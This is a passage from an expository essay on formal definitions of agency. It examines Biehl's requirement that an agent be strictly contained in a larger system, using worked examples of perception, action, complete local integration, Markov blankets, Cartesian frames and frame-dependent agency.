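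Accounts differ on whether an agent must also affect its environment. Biehl allows an entity to act without changing anything outside itself, and he notes that even the entire future of its environment may be the same as if it had acted differently. He calls this a particularly weak notion of action. Franklin and Graesser require much more: an agent's actions must affect the environment in a way that changes what the agent senses later. They deny that a payroll program is an agent, partly because its output does not normally affect its later input. An entity that senses its surroundings and responds only by changing its own state would fail their test but could still perceive and act in Biehl's sense.

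Biehl's wording is also less strict about whether something is an agent at a particular moment. Franklin and Graesser's robot stops being an agent when someone switches off the lights, because its sensors no longer detect anything. But the robot is still strictly contained in a larger system, because the dark room still exists and is not part of the robot. Definition 64 does not specify whether an agent has to perceive at every moment or only at some, so it is unclear whether the robot is still an agent by that definition.

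## What perception, action and goals need outside the agent

Besides a strictly larger system, Definition 64 requires perception, action and goal-directedness. If any of these three is impossible without something outside the agent, then they already imply the "strictly larger" requirement. Otherwise, Biehl has added a separate requirement that needs its own defence.

### Perception as a grouping of environments

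Biehl uses "perception" for every effect the environment has on the agent, without distinguishing it from experience or sensory input. To find out what an agent perceives, he sorts the states of its environment into groups. Two environment states belong to the same group if they give the agent the same probability of entering each possible next state. The agent can respond only to which group the environment is in.

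He takes the method from work on the perception-action loop, a model with one agent process and one environment process, each influencing the other's next state. If m is the agent's current state, two environment states e and e′ belong together when

> p(m′ | m, e) = p(m′ | m, e′) for every possible next agent state m′.

His example has an agent with two states and an environment with three. He leaves the chances as letters, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that a microbe either rests or swims, and that the water around it is clear, cloudy or sugary. The microbe is resting now. The table gives the chance that it will still be resting one step later, for three different microbes:

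| | Clear | Cloudy | Sugary | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbe A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Microbe B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Microbe C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Microbe A perceives sugar but can't tell clear water from cloudy. Microbe B can tell all three kinds of water apart. For microbe C, all three fall into one group, because the differences between them don't affect what it does next. Biehl interprets this as having no perception.

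The groups capture all of the environment's influence on the agent. Biehl and Polani state a theorem to this effect. If we insert a sensor that passes on only the group, and treat the agent's influence on the environment the same way, every joint history of agent and environment keeps the same probability.

Biehl doesn't discuss what happens when there is no environment, but his definition implies that an entity that fills the system at some step perceives nothing at that step, whatever the laws are. An environment of n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ possible states, so an environment with no variables has 2⁰ = 1, the state in which there is nothing to specify. A single state can form only one group, and perception requires at least two groups.

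The permanently dead border cells from the previous section also have only one joint state, so strict containment is not enough for perception. For an agent to perceive something, at least one variable outside it must be able to take different values, and the difference must affect the agent's next state.

This is the most direct argument from the rest of the definition to a larger system. It assumes that perception is influence from outside, which one could dispute, since people feel hunger and their own heartbeat. Biehl's definition counts the heart's effect on the brain as perception if the agent is the brain alone, but if the agent is the whole body, it treats that effect as part of how the agent's own state develops. Anyone who thinks a body perceives itself will reject the definition, and then the inference fails, because the parts of a system with no outside can still affect one another.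 But in each such case one part senses another part outside it, and it takes a further argument to show that the whole perceives.

### Perception for things that move

The perception-action loop assumes that the agent occupies the same variables in every history. A glider doesn't, so Biehl needs a version for patterns. But a pattern is a finished history, so whatever influenced it has already done so, and it has no alternative next states. Biehl therefore considers all the entities that match the pattern exactly up to a given step and still exist one step later. Their next time-slices serve as the agent's possible next states, and he groups the environments by how likely they make each one.

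He tries this out on the noisy two-variable chain. The entity that ends up filling both variables occupies the bottom one at the first step, with value 1, and the top one at the second, with value 0. Another entity starts the same way but has value 1 in the top variable at the second step. At the first step, the top variable is the environment of both entities. Given that one of the two occurs, the chance that it is the first entity is about 99 per cent if the top variable starts at 0 and about 1 per cent if it starts at 1. The two environments therefore fall into different groups, and the entity perceives the top variable.

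The method gives a unique answer only if entities with the same past never later differ within a single history, and Biehl's proposed entities don't meet this condition. He therefore has to choose which alternatives to compare, and a different choice changes the percentages slightly. The choice doesn't affect the case without an environment, where every choice gives one group.

In his other small chain, the two variables never change or interact. No entity in it perceives anything, even though each has a variable outside it at every step.

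### The four conditions for an action

Nothing in a Markov chain can make anything happen beyond what the rules bring about, so Biehl uses the limits of observers to distinguish actions from other events.

Biehl points out that people once explained lightning as the act of a god and stopped when they understood the mechanism. Nobody calls a sunrise an action. People still attribute actions to animals, whose nervous systems are hidden from view and extremely complicated. Biehl suspects that if we could follow everything in a brain, its workings would look to us like an apple falling to the ground. An event that no observer inside the universe could predict would look like an action to all of them, which lets him define action without defining observers.

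Definition 76 puts the idea into four conditions. An entity acts between one step and the next if it exists at both and there is an alternative entity, also existing at both, such that:

1. the alternative occurs in a different history, and that history is possible;
2. at the earlier step, the two entities occupy the same variables;
3. at the earlier step, everything outside them is the same in both histories;
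4. at the later step, the two entities differ.

Under the third condition, anyone watching from the surroundings is in exactly the same state in both histories, and so can't know which of the two entities is there. Even an observer who could once tell them apart must have lost all trace of the difference.

These conditions are easy to meet. In the chain where nothing changes, the left variable counts as acting just by staying at 1, because it could have been 0 with the right variable unchanged, and it would then have been 0 at the next step too. Biehl says he made the definition weak on purpose. He relies on a good choice of entities to avoid counting arbitrary events as actions.

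Suppose that the entity fills the whole system at the earlier step. Biehl doesn't consider this case either, but we can apply his conditions to it. The second condition requires the alternative to fill the system too. The third compares their surroundings, which are both empty, so it holds automatically, just as "all my sisters are doctors" is true of someone with no sisters. Only the first and fourth conditions still restrict anything, and they require another possible history in which an entity fills the system at the earlier step but looks different one step later.

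The unchanging chain has four possible histories, one for each pair of starting values. If every pattern counts as an entity, so does each of these complete histories. Each differs from the other three at every step, so each acts at both the first and second steps, even though nothing in the chain ever changes. If the chain could start in only one way, it would have only one possible history and would never act. A system with nothing outside it therefore "acts" only in the sense that its history could have gone differently.

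So the action clause, as Biehl wrote it, does not imply a larger system. This may seem wrong, because the third condition was meant to keep observers in the surroundings from predicting the event, and here there are no surroundings to contain observers. We could require the surroundings to be non-empty, but that would just write strict containment into the definition of action.

A stronger notion of action would better support the claim that an agent needs something outside it. Biehl mentions the option of requiring that the environment differ after the action, and Franklin and Graesser similarly require that an agent affect what it later senses. Both requirements need something outside the agent where the effect can appear, but only at the later step, when the effect occurs. An entity that filled the whole system at one step and only half of it at the next could still meet them, provided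 that the state of the other half depended on the entity's earlier state.

### Freedom from an environment that isn't there

Researchers who work with the perception-action loop have a number for something close to action. According to Biehl, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed it in 2008 as part of a measure of autonomy. They call it non-heteronomy, where heteronomy means being under the rule of something else. It is the uncertainty that remains about the agent's next state M once we know the environment's current state E:

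> H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) = − Σₑ p(e) Σₘ p(m | e) log₂ p(m | e)

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the uncertainty for one environment state, in bits. It is 0 when the next agent state is certain and 1 when there are two equally likely possibilities. The outer sum averages over the environment states. Suppose the three kinds of water are equally common, and microbe A's chances for its next state are the same whether it is now resting or swimming. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits in clear or cloudy water and 0.72 bits in sugary water, which averages to about 0.55 bits. If the water fully determined a microbe's next state, the average would be 0.

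Biehl and Polani prove that in the perception-action loop this number is above zero if and only if some entity acts at that step. Entity actions are therefore a more local version of non-heteronomy, and they can also occur in systems where the agent moves from one set of variables to another.

Without an environment, H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) becomes H(Mₜ₊₁), the uncertainty about the next state of everything. (This too follows from the definitions, though Biehl and Polani don't discuss the case.) A system that consists of one fair coin, tossed at each step, scores 1 bit, the maximum for two states. It is completely free of control by its environment because it has no environment.

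Biehl notes that an independent coin gets the top score even when there is an environment, and that the full measure addresses this with a second component, self-determination. This is the degree to which the agent's current state fixes its next one, and the coin has none. But adding this component still doesn't make an environment necessary. Suppose a universe contains only a clock that alternates between "tick" and "tock" and starts on either with equal chance. Its next state has 1 bit of uncertainty for someone who doesn't know the current one, but the current state fixes the next one completely. The clock therefore scores as high as a two-state system can on both components without an environment.

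### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Biehl gives no definition of goal-directedness from which to derive a need for something outside the agent. He expects goal-directedness to link an entity's perceptions and actions, since the actions must somehow suit the perceptions. If he is right, goals require something outside the agent because perceptions do, and the clause about goals adds no further requirement.

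He hopes that goals will exclude random events, which he doesn't want to count as actions. In the noisy chain he found two entities that match at one step, in matching surroundings, and then occupy different variables at the next. This is an action by the four conditions, but only noise can account for the difference. One solution he considers is that such an entity could act in this thin sense without ever being an agent, because its action serves no goal. Biehl and Polani also expect goals to exclude random events, though they admit that the usefulness of random number generators might be a counterexample.

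An agent's goals seem to give it a further need for an outside only if they are about something other than the agent. A beetle trying to get away from a pile of dung needs a pile that is not part of the beetle. A goal about the agent's own condition, such as keeping a steady temperature, doesn't refer to anything else.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, use the philosopher Ernest Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour. A system's behaviour is persistent if the system returns to its course after something knocks it off, and plastic if the system can find that course from many starting points. Neither definition refers to anything outside the system, and a system can meet both with nothing outside it.

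To make a point about symmetry, Biehl's thesis describes a system that he compares to a thermostat. It has one controlling variable and many others, each either 0 or 1. The controller is 1 when at most half of the others are 1, and 0 otherwise. At each step, each of the others has a small chance of taking on the controller's value and otherwise stays as it is. With 100 of these variables and a 1 per cent chance, a system that starts with all of them at 0 will have about half of them at 1 after some 70 steps, and then stay close to that level. It reaches this balance from any starting point and corrects random deviations from it. Even if the controller and the 100 variables were all that existed, the system would keep itself in balance.

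One can deny that this is a real goal because the system is too simple, as many people would for an ordinary thermostat. But adding something outside the system wouldn't make it less simple.

### Field theory

According to Babcock and McShea's field theory, goals require something larger than the agent, because a goal-directed entity always moves within a larger field that directs it. A sunflower, for example, turns with the sun's light. The cells of an embryo follow chemical gradients that extend over many cells, and when one cell strays, the gradient brings it back.

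Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, before other beetles can steal it. The pattern of polarized light in the sky keeps it on course. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the machinery inside the beetle, though necessary, can't provide the direction. A built-in map would mislead the beetle whenever the ground didn't match it, and a built-in sequence of leg movements would fail after the first stumble.

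If every goal-directed thing needs a larger field, and every agent is goal-directed, it seems to follow that every agent is part of something larger. For the beetle, the larger thing is the beetle and the light in the sky together, since the light alone does not include the beetle. Goal-directedness would then support Biehl's condition, as perception does.

The inference fails because, in the theory, an agent contains both the guiding field and the part it guides. Babcock and McShea contrast two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries the first one out, while the second is swimming away from noisy children. Both are goal-directed in the theory's sense, but only the second is acting as an agent, because the field that mainly directs her movement is inside her. That field is a large-scale state of her brain, corresponding to wanting peace and quiet, and it directs the smaller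 centres that control her muscles.

So the guided part has to lie within something larger, and that larger thing can be the agent itself. The self-balancing system has roughly this structure. The state of all 100 variables together directs each variable through the controller, so both the guidance and the variables it guides are inside the system. Babcock and McShea hold that something is more of an agent the more its guidance comes from within and the more layers of nested fields it has. A system doesn't rank lower on that scale for having nothing outside it, which leaves room for the claim that the universe itself acts.

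Their own example shows that real agents are less self-contained than this. The children's noise, which they describe as an external field, also directs the second swimmer, who would have had no reason to leave without it. But it reaches her through her hearing, so the outside influence again depends on perception. The theory's scope is also controversial. On this theory, a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, if only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The beetle experiments support the claim that some animals depend on outside guidance to get somewhere, but they don't bear on goals that concern only the agent's own state.

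### One moment without an outside

Of the three clauses, only perception requires something outside the agent, and only at the steps when the agent perceives. Biehl requires something outside the agent at every step of its existence. Whether this is justified depends on whether an agent must perceive at every step, which Definition 64 does not specify.

Requiring constant perception would be a bad idea. Suppose a fourth microbe, D, responds to sugar only while swimming. While it rests, its chance of still resting at the next step is 0.9 whatever the water is like, so by Biehl's method it perceives nothing at those steps, although water surrounds it. It would be strange to say that D stops being an agent whenever it rests. Taken literally, the requirement would also rule out every agent in a finite chain, because perception at a step involves the entity's next time-slice, and an entity has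 none at its last step.

But if an agent only has to perceive some of the time, it is hard to see why an entity should be disqualified for filling the system for one step. It perceives before that step and perhaps afterwards, and the microbe still counts as an agent despite a long rest in which it perceives nothing.

One could reply that the microbe keeps the capacity to perceive while it isn't using it. Biehl's two versions of the grouping make this precise. The standard version for the perception-action loop puts two environment states together only if they have the same effect in every state the agent might be in. The version in his example, which he carries over to patterns, considers only the state the agent is actually in. For the resting microbe, the standard version still separates sugary water from the rest, because the difference would matter if the microbe were swimming, while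 the other version gives one group. We could use the standard version to describe the capacity to perceive and the other to describe its use. An entity that fills the system has only one environment state, so both versions give one group.

The reply isn't decisive, because "capacity" can mean different things. People in a completely dark cave can still see in the sense that their eyes work. An entity that fills the system for a step may keep its capacity in the same sense, if it is built to respond to an outside whenever it has one. Franklin and Graesser, by contrast, say that their robot stops being an agent in the dark. Their view excludes the entity that fills the system, but it also excludes a robot in a dark room, which is strictly contained. To exclude the entity but not the robot, as Biehl needs to, we have to say that a capacity to perceive requires an outside that could vary, even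 if the agent is currently insensitive to it. That is very close to assuming his condition.

A better reason to treat the two cases differently is what happens afterwards. While the microbe rests, the water keeps changing for reasons unrelated to it, so when the microbe swims again, it may meet sugar that it could not have predicted from its own past. After an entity has filled the system, only chance can surprise it in this way, because the next state of a Markov chain depends only on the present state, which at that moment is the entity's own.

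The microbe perceives again as soon as it swims, but in a system without randomness, an entity that has nothing outside it for even one step never perceives again. Imagine a pattern in the Game of Life that fills a small grid at step 10 and only part of it from step 11 on. Biehl compares a pattern only with entities that share its past, and he considers only environments that can occur together with one of those entities. The past now includes the whole grid at step 10, and the rules determine every later cell from that. Only one environment can therefore occur at each later step, which leaves only one group, so the pattern perceives nothing. Biehl doesn't draw this consequence, but it follows from his definition for patterns.

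Randomness makes this argument much weaker. If each cell had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the rule, the surroundings at step 11 could vary, and the entity could perceive them straight away.

The result also depends partly on how strict the definition for patterns is, because it counts only what the agent's past leaves open. In the uninsulated room from the previous section, whether the thermostat is on at one step determines whether the room is warm at the next. From the second step on, the thermostat's past therefore leaves only one possible state of the room, so by this definition the thermostat perceives nothing more, even though its sensor works perfectly. If the room may or may not be insulated, it could be either cold or warm after the thermostat has been off, on, on, off, off, and the thermostat does perceive which.

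A pattern that fills the system only at its last step loses no chance to perceive or act. Perception and action both involve a next time-slice, so no entity perceives or acts at its last step, however much there is around it. The entity from the noisy chain fills both variables only at its last step, yet Definition 64 excludes it. The clauses about perception and action can't account for this exclusion, so it has to rest on the ordinary idea that an environment exists for as long as the agent does.

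## Starting from the whole, or from an agent paired with its environment

Most mathematical models of agents can't be used to test the "strictly larger" requirement, because the modeller starts with an agent and an environment and defines the whole as the two together. Biehl instead starts with a system in which nothing is labelled, and then looks for agents in it.

### The loop as a pairing

The best-known model that begins with a pair is the perception-action loop. At each step it has one variable M for the agent (the letter stands for "memory") and one variable E for the environment. The next state of each depends, perhaps by chance, on the current states of both:

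> p(mₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁ | mₜ, eₜ) = p(mₜ₊₁ | mₜ, eₜ) × p(eₜ₊₁ | mₜ, eₜ)

We saw in the previous section that grouping environment states by their effect on the agent gives the agent's perceptions. Similarly, two agent states count as the same action if they have the same effect on what the environment does next. Biehl and Polani call this setup convenient, and researchers have used it to define measures of autonomy, embodiment and empowerment (roughly, how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses).

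The agent in a loop exists in every possible history and always occupies the same variables. We could also swap the labels "agent" and "environment". In the earlier example of the thermostat and the uninsulated room, the thermostat comes on after the room is cold, and the room becomes warm after the thermostat is on. If we call the room the agent, the thermostat is its environment. The two states of the thermostat lead to different states of the room, so the room perceives the thermostat exactly as the thermostat perceived the room, and the equations don't determine which of them is the agent.

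The loop doesn't require agent and environment to interact. Biehl points out that two series of independent random events fit its structure, so a coin tossed at every step could be the "agent" and a second such coin its environment. Researchers therefore add conditions, such as autonomy, to separate real agents from the rest.

Every agent in a loop is strictly contained, because E is there at every step. But the loop has no way to represent an agent without an environment, so this is no evidence that agents need something outside them.

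### What a definition of things must leave possible

Someone who starts from the whole must first say which of its parts are things. Biehl's main tool for this is what he calls the non-preclusion argument:

1. Every agent is an entity, so the entity set must include every agent.
2. Some agents have a certain feature.
3. A proposed definition of entities makes that feature impossible.
4. So the proposed definition leaves out some agents, and we should reject it.

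Biehl requires only that the definition allow entities to have the feature, not that every entity have it. If every entity had to have it, each new feature would shrink the set of entities, perhaps until none were left.

He applies the argument to three phenomena. One is composite structure. A glider consists of several cells and lasts for several steps, so a definition that recognized only single cells or single moments would miss it. Such a definition would also miss the spots in some simulations of reacting chemicals, because each spot covers a region of the simulated surface.

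Things can also change their parts, as a glider in the Game of Life does when it moves and a living cell does when it exchanges molecules. A block, a square of four live cells, stays in place and keeps the same parts as long as nothing disturbs it. A definition that allowed only things like blocks would exclude gliders and bacteria.

The remaining phenomenon is variation between histories. A glider may cross a grid in one history, take a different path in another, and not exist at all in a third. Two gliders in different histories can also occupy the same cells with different values. In Biehl's example they differ in just two cells, which have swapped values. As before, "#" is a live cell, "o" is a dead cell that belongs to the glider, and "." is a cell outside it:

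```
one history    another history
. o o o .      . o o o .
. o # o o      . o # o o
o o o # o      o o # # o
o # # # o      o # o # o
o o o o o      o o o o o
```

This last phenomenon is harder to establish for real organisms, because we can observe only one history of our universe. Biehl argues for it from the symmetry of physical laws. If two identical aquariums contain one fish each, the laws suggest that either fish could have been where the other is.

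Biehl, Ikegami and Polani made an earlier version of the argument in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*. They imagined a dynamical model of the entire biosphere and required any way of representing agents in it to be compatible with metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation. The thesis replaces metabolism and motility with changing parts. This is a natural generalization, since an organism can change which variables it occupies by exchanging matter or by moving.

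### Why patterns rather than variables

The first two phenomena don't settle whether an entity is a set of variables or a pattern of values. We could list the cells that a glider occupies at each step and say that this set of variables is the glider. The set can include many cells, and different ones at different steps.

A set of variables is the same in every history, and only its values change. In a history where the grid is empty, the cells on our list still exist at the same steps, but all of them are dead. If the set were the glider, there would be a glider on that empty grid. Biehl chooses entities from among the patterns because a pattern includes the values, so it can occur in one history and be absent from another.

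A modeller could turn the glider back into a process of the kind the loop needs by defining a variable that follows it around, such as "the glider's current shape, wherever it is". But to define that variable for every history, the modeller must already be able to say what counts as the glider in each one, so the variable can't be used to find the glider.

The case for patterns is good but not conclusive, and Biehl describes his arguments as heuristic. He says that a definition of entities should allow for birth, death, growth and replication, but that he has not investigated these phenomena.

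### The loop as one entity set

Having moved to patterns, Biehl can recover the loop as a special case. Its entity set consists of every possible sequence of agent states:

> { (m₀, m₁, …, mₙ) : each mₜ is a possible state of the agent at step t }

For a thermostat over six steps, this set has 2⁶ = 64 members, one for each sequence of on and off states. Only four can occur with the uninsulated room, one for each joint starting state. Exactly one member occurs in each history. All 64 occupy the same six variables, so the entities in different histories can differ only in their values.

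Biehl shows that, for this entity set, his definition of perception agrees with the one researchers already used for the loop. Under his definition of action, some entity in this set acts exactly when the non-heteronomy from the previous section is above zero. This differs from the loop's own actions, which group agent states by their effect on the environment. His framework still includes the pairing as one choice among many. In the thermostat's chain, we could instead choose all sequences of room states, or all joint sequences of thermostat and room states, in which case every entity would fill the whole system at every step.

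So the loop guarantees strict containment only because of its entity set. Biehl's general framework allows other entity sets, for which the condition can fail.

### The problem of identity

This freedom means that someone has to choose the entity set. Biehl calls this the problem of identity, and he thinks a good solution should explain why an animal's leg belongs with the rest of the animal and not with a nearby tree trunk.

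Many existing methods look for structures within one time step and then match them up across steps. This usually works for a lone glider. But if two gliders collide and one comes out, methods that highlight gliders at each step don't determine whether it is the first, the second, or a new one. Biehl avoids the matching by assessing whole patterns, which already extend through time.

His proposal, *complete local integration*, formalizes the idea that every part of a thing makes every other part more probable. Isolated arms are rare compared with arms on bodies, and half a soap bubble lasts only a fraction of a second. But the presence of a monkey's leg hardly changes the chance of finding a piece of tree trunk.

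To calculate the score of a pattern x, first divide it into parts. Let π be one such division, and compare the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

> score of x under π = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × … ) ]

Then do this for every way of dividing the pattern into at least two parts, and keep the lowest result:

> ι(x) = the minimum, over all such divisions π, of the score of x under π

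The pattern is an entity if ι(x) is greater than zero. Biehl takes the minimum over all divisions because a single division into independent parts is enough to show that the pattern is several things. One can also interpret the score under a division as the strength of the evidence that the pattern's occurrence provides for the full joint description over the hypothesis that those parts are independent.

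### Two bits that have nothing to do with each other

Biehl's simplest example is the chain from earlier with two independent variables that never change. Each of its four possible histories has probability 1/4.

The pattern "the left variable is 1 at all three steps" has probability 1/2. It can be split into the first step and the other two, and each part also has probability 1/2 because either part determines the other. The ratio is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2) = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1, so this division scores 1 bit. Splitting the pattern into three single steps gives 1/2 ÷ 1/8 = 4, or 2 bits. The minimum is 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity.

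The pair "the left variable is 1 and the right variable is 0 at the first step" has probability 1/4, and each of its two parts has probability 1/2. The ratio is 1 and the score is 0, so this pair is not an entity.

The complete history fails for the same reason. There are 203 ways to group its six values, including leaving them all together. Biehl calculated the score for each grouping and found values from 0 to 4 bits. Of the groupings that divide the values, only the one that separates the left variable's history from the right variable's scores 0, but that is enough to disqualify the complete history.

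That result fits the disintegration theorem, which Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) proved in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*. They sort all the ways of dividing a history by score and, at each score, keep only the divisions that can't be split further without reaching a higher score. The parts of the remaining divisions are entities, except for single values, which have no parts to compare. In the example, only the division into the two separate variables remains at the lowest score.

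### When the whole history is one thing

In the example, complete local integration excludes the whole only because the variables are independent, so we cannot conclude that it always will.

Suppose instead that the two variables always agree. Both are 0 throughout, or both are 1 throughout, with equal chance. There are now two possible histories, each with probability 1/2. Any part of a history fixes all the rest, so every part has probability 1/2 as well. Dividing the complete history into k parts gives

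> log₂ [ (1/2) / (1/2)ᵏ ] = k − 1 bits.

Dividing the complete history into two parts gives the lowest score, 1 bit. The complete history is therefore an entity, with the same score as the separate histories in Biehl's example. It occupies both variables at every step, so nothing is left outside it.

Biehl's noisy chain, whose pair of values has a 97 per cent chance of staying the same at each step, behaves in a similar way. A complete history without any change has probability 1/4 × 0.97², or about 0.2352. The lowest-scoring division is again between the two variables. Each keeps its value at a given step with probability 0.98 (one of the three 1 per cent changes affects only the other variable), so the history of each has probability 1/2 × 0.98² = 0.4802. The table compares this case with the others:

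| Pattern | Probability of the whole | Lowest-scoring division | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent bit, all three steps | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, one step | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0 |
| Two independent bits, complete history | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0 |
| Two agreeing bits, complete history | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Noisy chain, complete history without change | 0.2352 | 0.4802 × 0.4802 | 0.029 |

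The noise makes the two variables slightly dependent, because they tend to stay the same together. The score is only 0.029 bits, but Biehl's criterion requires only that it be above zero. Complete histories in which something changes fail the test, because separating the steps before a change from those after it gives a negative score. But there is a 94 per cent chance that nothing changes during the three steps, so in most runs of this chain the complete history is one entity.

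Raising the threshold to half a bit, for example, would exclude the complete history of the noisy chain but not that of the two agreeing bits. No threshold could exclude the agreeing bits' complete history while keeping the separate histories in Biehl's example, because both score exactly 1 bit.

This need not be a fault in the measure. If two variables always agree and never change, it is reasonable to say that they form one thing, even if nothing else exists, just as a universe could consist of a single rock. The definition of an agent, not the measure, has to exclude such cases, as with the entity that ends up filling the noisy chain.

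In practice, nobody can compute the measure for systems of an interesting size, because the number of divisions rises from 203 for six variables to more than a billion for fifteen. A seven-by-seven Game of Life grid followed for three steps has 147 variables. In the thesis, Biehl calculated the entities only for chains with two variables and three steps, and he concluded that formal proofs are likely to be more useful than simulations. So nobody has yet shown whether a glider is an entity by this criterion.

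### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also begins with a whole system and looks for living things in it, but he uses a different criterion. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he proposed to find them by their *Markov blankets*. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in a statistical sense. Once we know the state b of the blanket, the internal state i and the external state e carry no further information about each other:

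> p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) × p(e | b)

Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin and tells Ben the result, and Ben tells Clara. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of coming out wrong. If we don't know what Ben heard, Clara's version matches the toss with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If we know what Ben heard, Clara's version has a 0.9 probability of matching his, whatever Anna tossed, so Ben's version is a blanket between the toss and Clara's version.

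Friston further divides the blanket into sensory states, which respond to the outside and affect the inside, and active states, which respond to the inside and affect the outside. A cell's membrane would serve as both. The cell then consists of its internal states and its blanket, and everything else in the system is external.

As in the loop, the labels "inside" and "outside" could be swapped. Ben's version separates Anna's toss from Clara's version, whichever of the two we call internal. Swapping the internal and external states also swaps the sensory and active states, but the structure stays the same. Markov blankets are also common. Even the three-person message chain has one, and it would be odd to find an agent there.

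Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a more general criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021). They distinguish the original use of blankets, as a feature of a statistical model that helps with inference, from Friston's use of them as real boundaries between organisms and the world. They argue that finding a blanket in a model isn't enough to show that a physical boundary exists, because that also requires assumptions about how the model relates to what it describes.

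In *A technical critique of some parts of the free energy principle* (2021), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that different papers define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and they gave counterexamples to a central lemma in Friston's original argument. They added that these problems don't rule out the general idea.

Biehl's thesis raises the problem of identity. Friston's 2013 formulation finds a blanket among the variables at one time, so it has the same difficulty with collisions as the methods for detecting gliders. Later researchers have tried to remove this limitation. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), for example, Beck and Ramstead let a variable switch between internal, external and blanket roles over time.

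The equation doesn't guarantee strict containment either. If we call every variable internal, no blanket or external variables remain, and the equation holds trivially. Friston's organisms have an outside because he assumes, in addition to the independence condition, that they exchange influences with external states.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, one of the writers of *Embedded Agency*, proposed a framework that combines the two orders. He introduced *Cartesian frames* in 2020. One begins with a set W of possible worlds, where each world is a complete way things could be. A frame over W then consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world to each pair of options:

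> A × E → W

A frame can be written as a table. Suppose that the worlds differ only in the weather and in whether someone takes an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Environment: rain | Environment: sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Never take it | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Take it only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Take it only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

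The agent controls whether there is an umbrella, since one option ensures it and another prevents it. The agent also observes the weather by Garrabrant's definition, because for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first in rain and the second in sun. If we delete the last two rows, the agent no longer has such an option for every pair, so it observes nothing about the weather.

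Swapping the table's rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the umbrella's owner the environment, so this framework has the same symmetry as the loop. Unlike the loop, it starts from a set of worlds, and we can put many frames on the same set, with the line between agent and environment in different places.

One of these frames has a single column, so its environment has only one option. Its agent has one option for each of the four worlds, which means the agent also chooses the weather. A Cartesian frame always includes an environment, but that environment may have no influence.

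Garrabrant proved that if the environment has at least one option, the agent can't both control and observe the same fact. The agent in the one-column frame controls every fact that varies between worlds, so it observes none of them. This is similar to the result in the previous section, where Biehl's definition, which comes from a quite different formalism, implied that an entity with nothing outside it perceives nothing.

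But a frame doesn't determine whether the agent is strictly contained in Biehl's sense, because it represents the agent as a set of options, not as part of any world. Each world might include a full description of the umbrella owner's body, but to apply Biehl's condition, we would have to specify which features of those worlds belong to the owner.

### Machines with inputs

Biehl later tried another starting point with Nathaniel Virgo. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) begins with a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state and produces outputs. The machine's rule specifies how likely each next state is, given the current state and input, but not where the inputs come from.

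An environment appears only when someone interprets the machine. The interpretation uses a POMDP, a standard model of making decisions without seeing the full state of the world. The interpretation assigns each of the machine's internal states a set of beliefs about the hidden state of this imagined world. These beliefs must change as probability theory requires when a new input arrives, and the machine's outputs must be the best ones for a given goal under its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with such an interpretation. This adds the goals that were missing from Biehl's thesis.

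A thermostat can show the difference between the imagined environment and a real one. Its input is a reading of "cold" or "warm", and its output switches a heater on or off. After a "cold" reading, we might interpret it as believing that the room is cold and acting to warm it. If we then connect the thermostat to a recording of old temperature readings, the heater no longer affects the thermostat's input, but the machine's rule is the same, so the same interpretation fits.

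The interpretation need not be unique. In a world where the labels on the readings are swapped and the switch controls a cooler, the same thermostat would seem to believe that the room is warm and to want it cold.

This approach assumes a place for something outside the machine without assuming what is there. If the machine had only one possible input, that input would carry no information, and anything the machine "believed" would depend only on its starting state and its own workings. With two or more possible inputs, something has to determine which one arrives, but the definition doesn't include it as part of a larger system. To check Biehl's condition, we would have to connect the machine to a source of inputs and describe both.

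### Agency relative to a frame

If an agent is a machine plus an interpretation, then whether something is an agent depends partly on us. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend a general version of this claim. They work on reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, and they start from the conditions that Barandiaran and his co-authors set out. They conclude that one can only judge whether a system is an agent relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

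- a boundary between what is internal and what is external;
- a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of what it does;
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones;
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary between an agent and its environment can shift. When a person explores with a stick, the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network, or only around the last few layers, which makes the earlier layers part of the environment. Moving the boundary can change important properties, such as which policy is best for the agent.

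The choice of goals matters because we can attribute a goal to anything. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of reaching 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. Abel and colleagues argue that we need a further principle to reject these goals as trivial, for example by asking whether the description helps us explain or predict anything. They leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof of their claim to later work.

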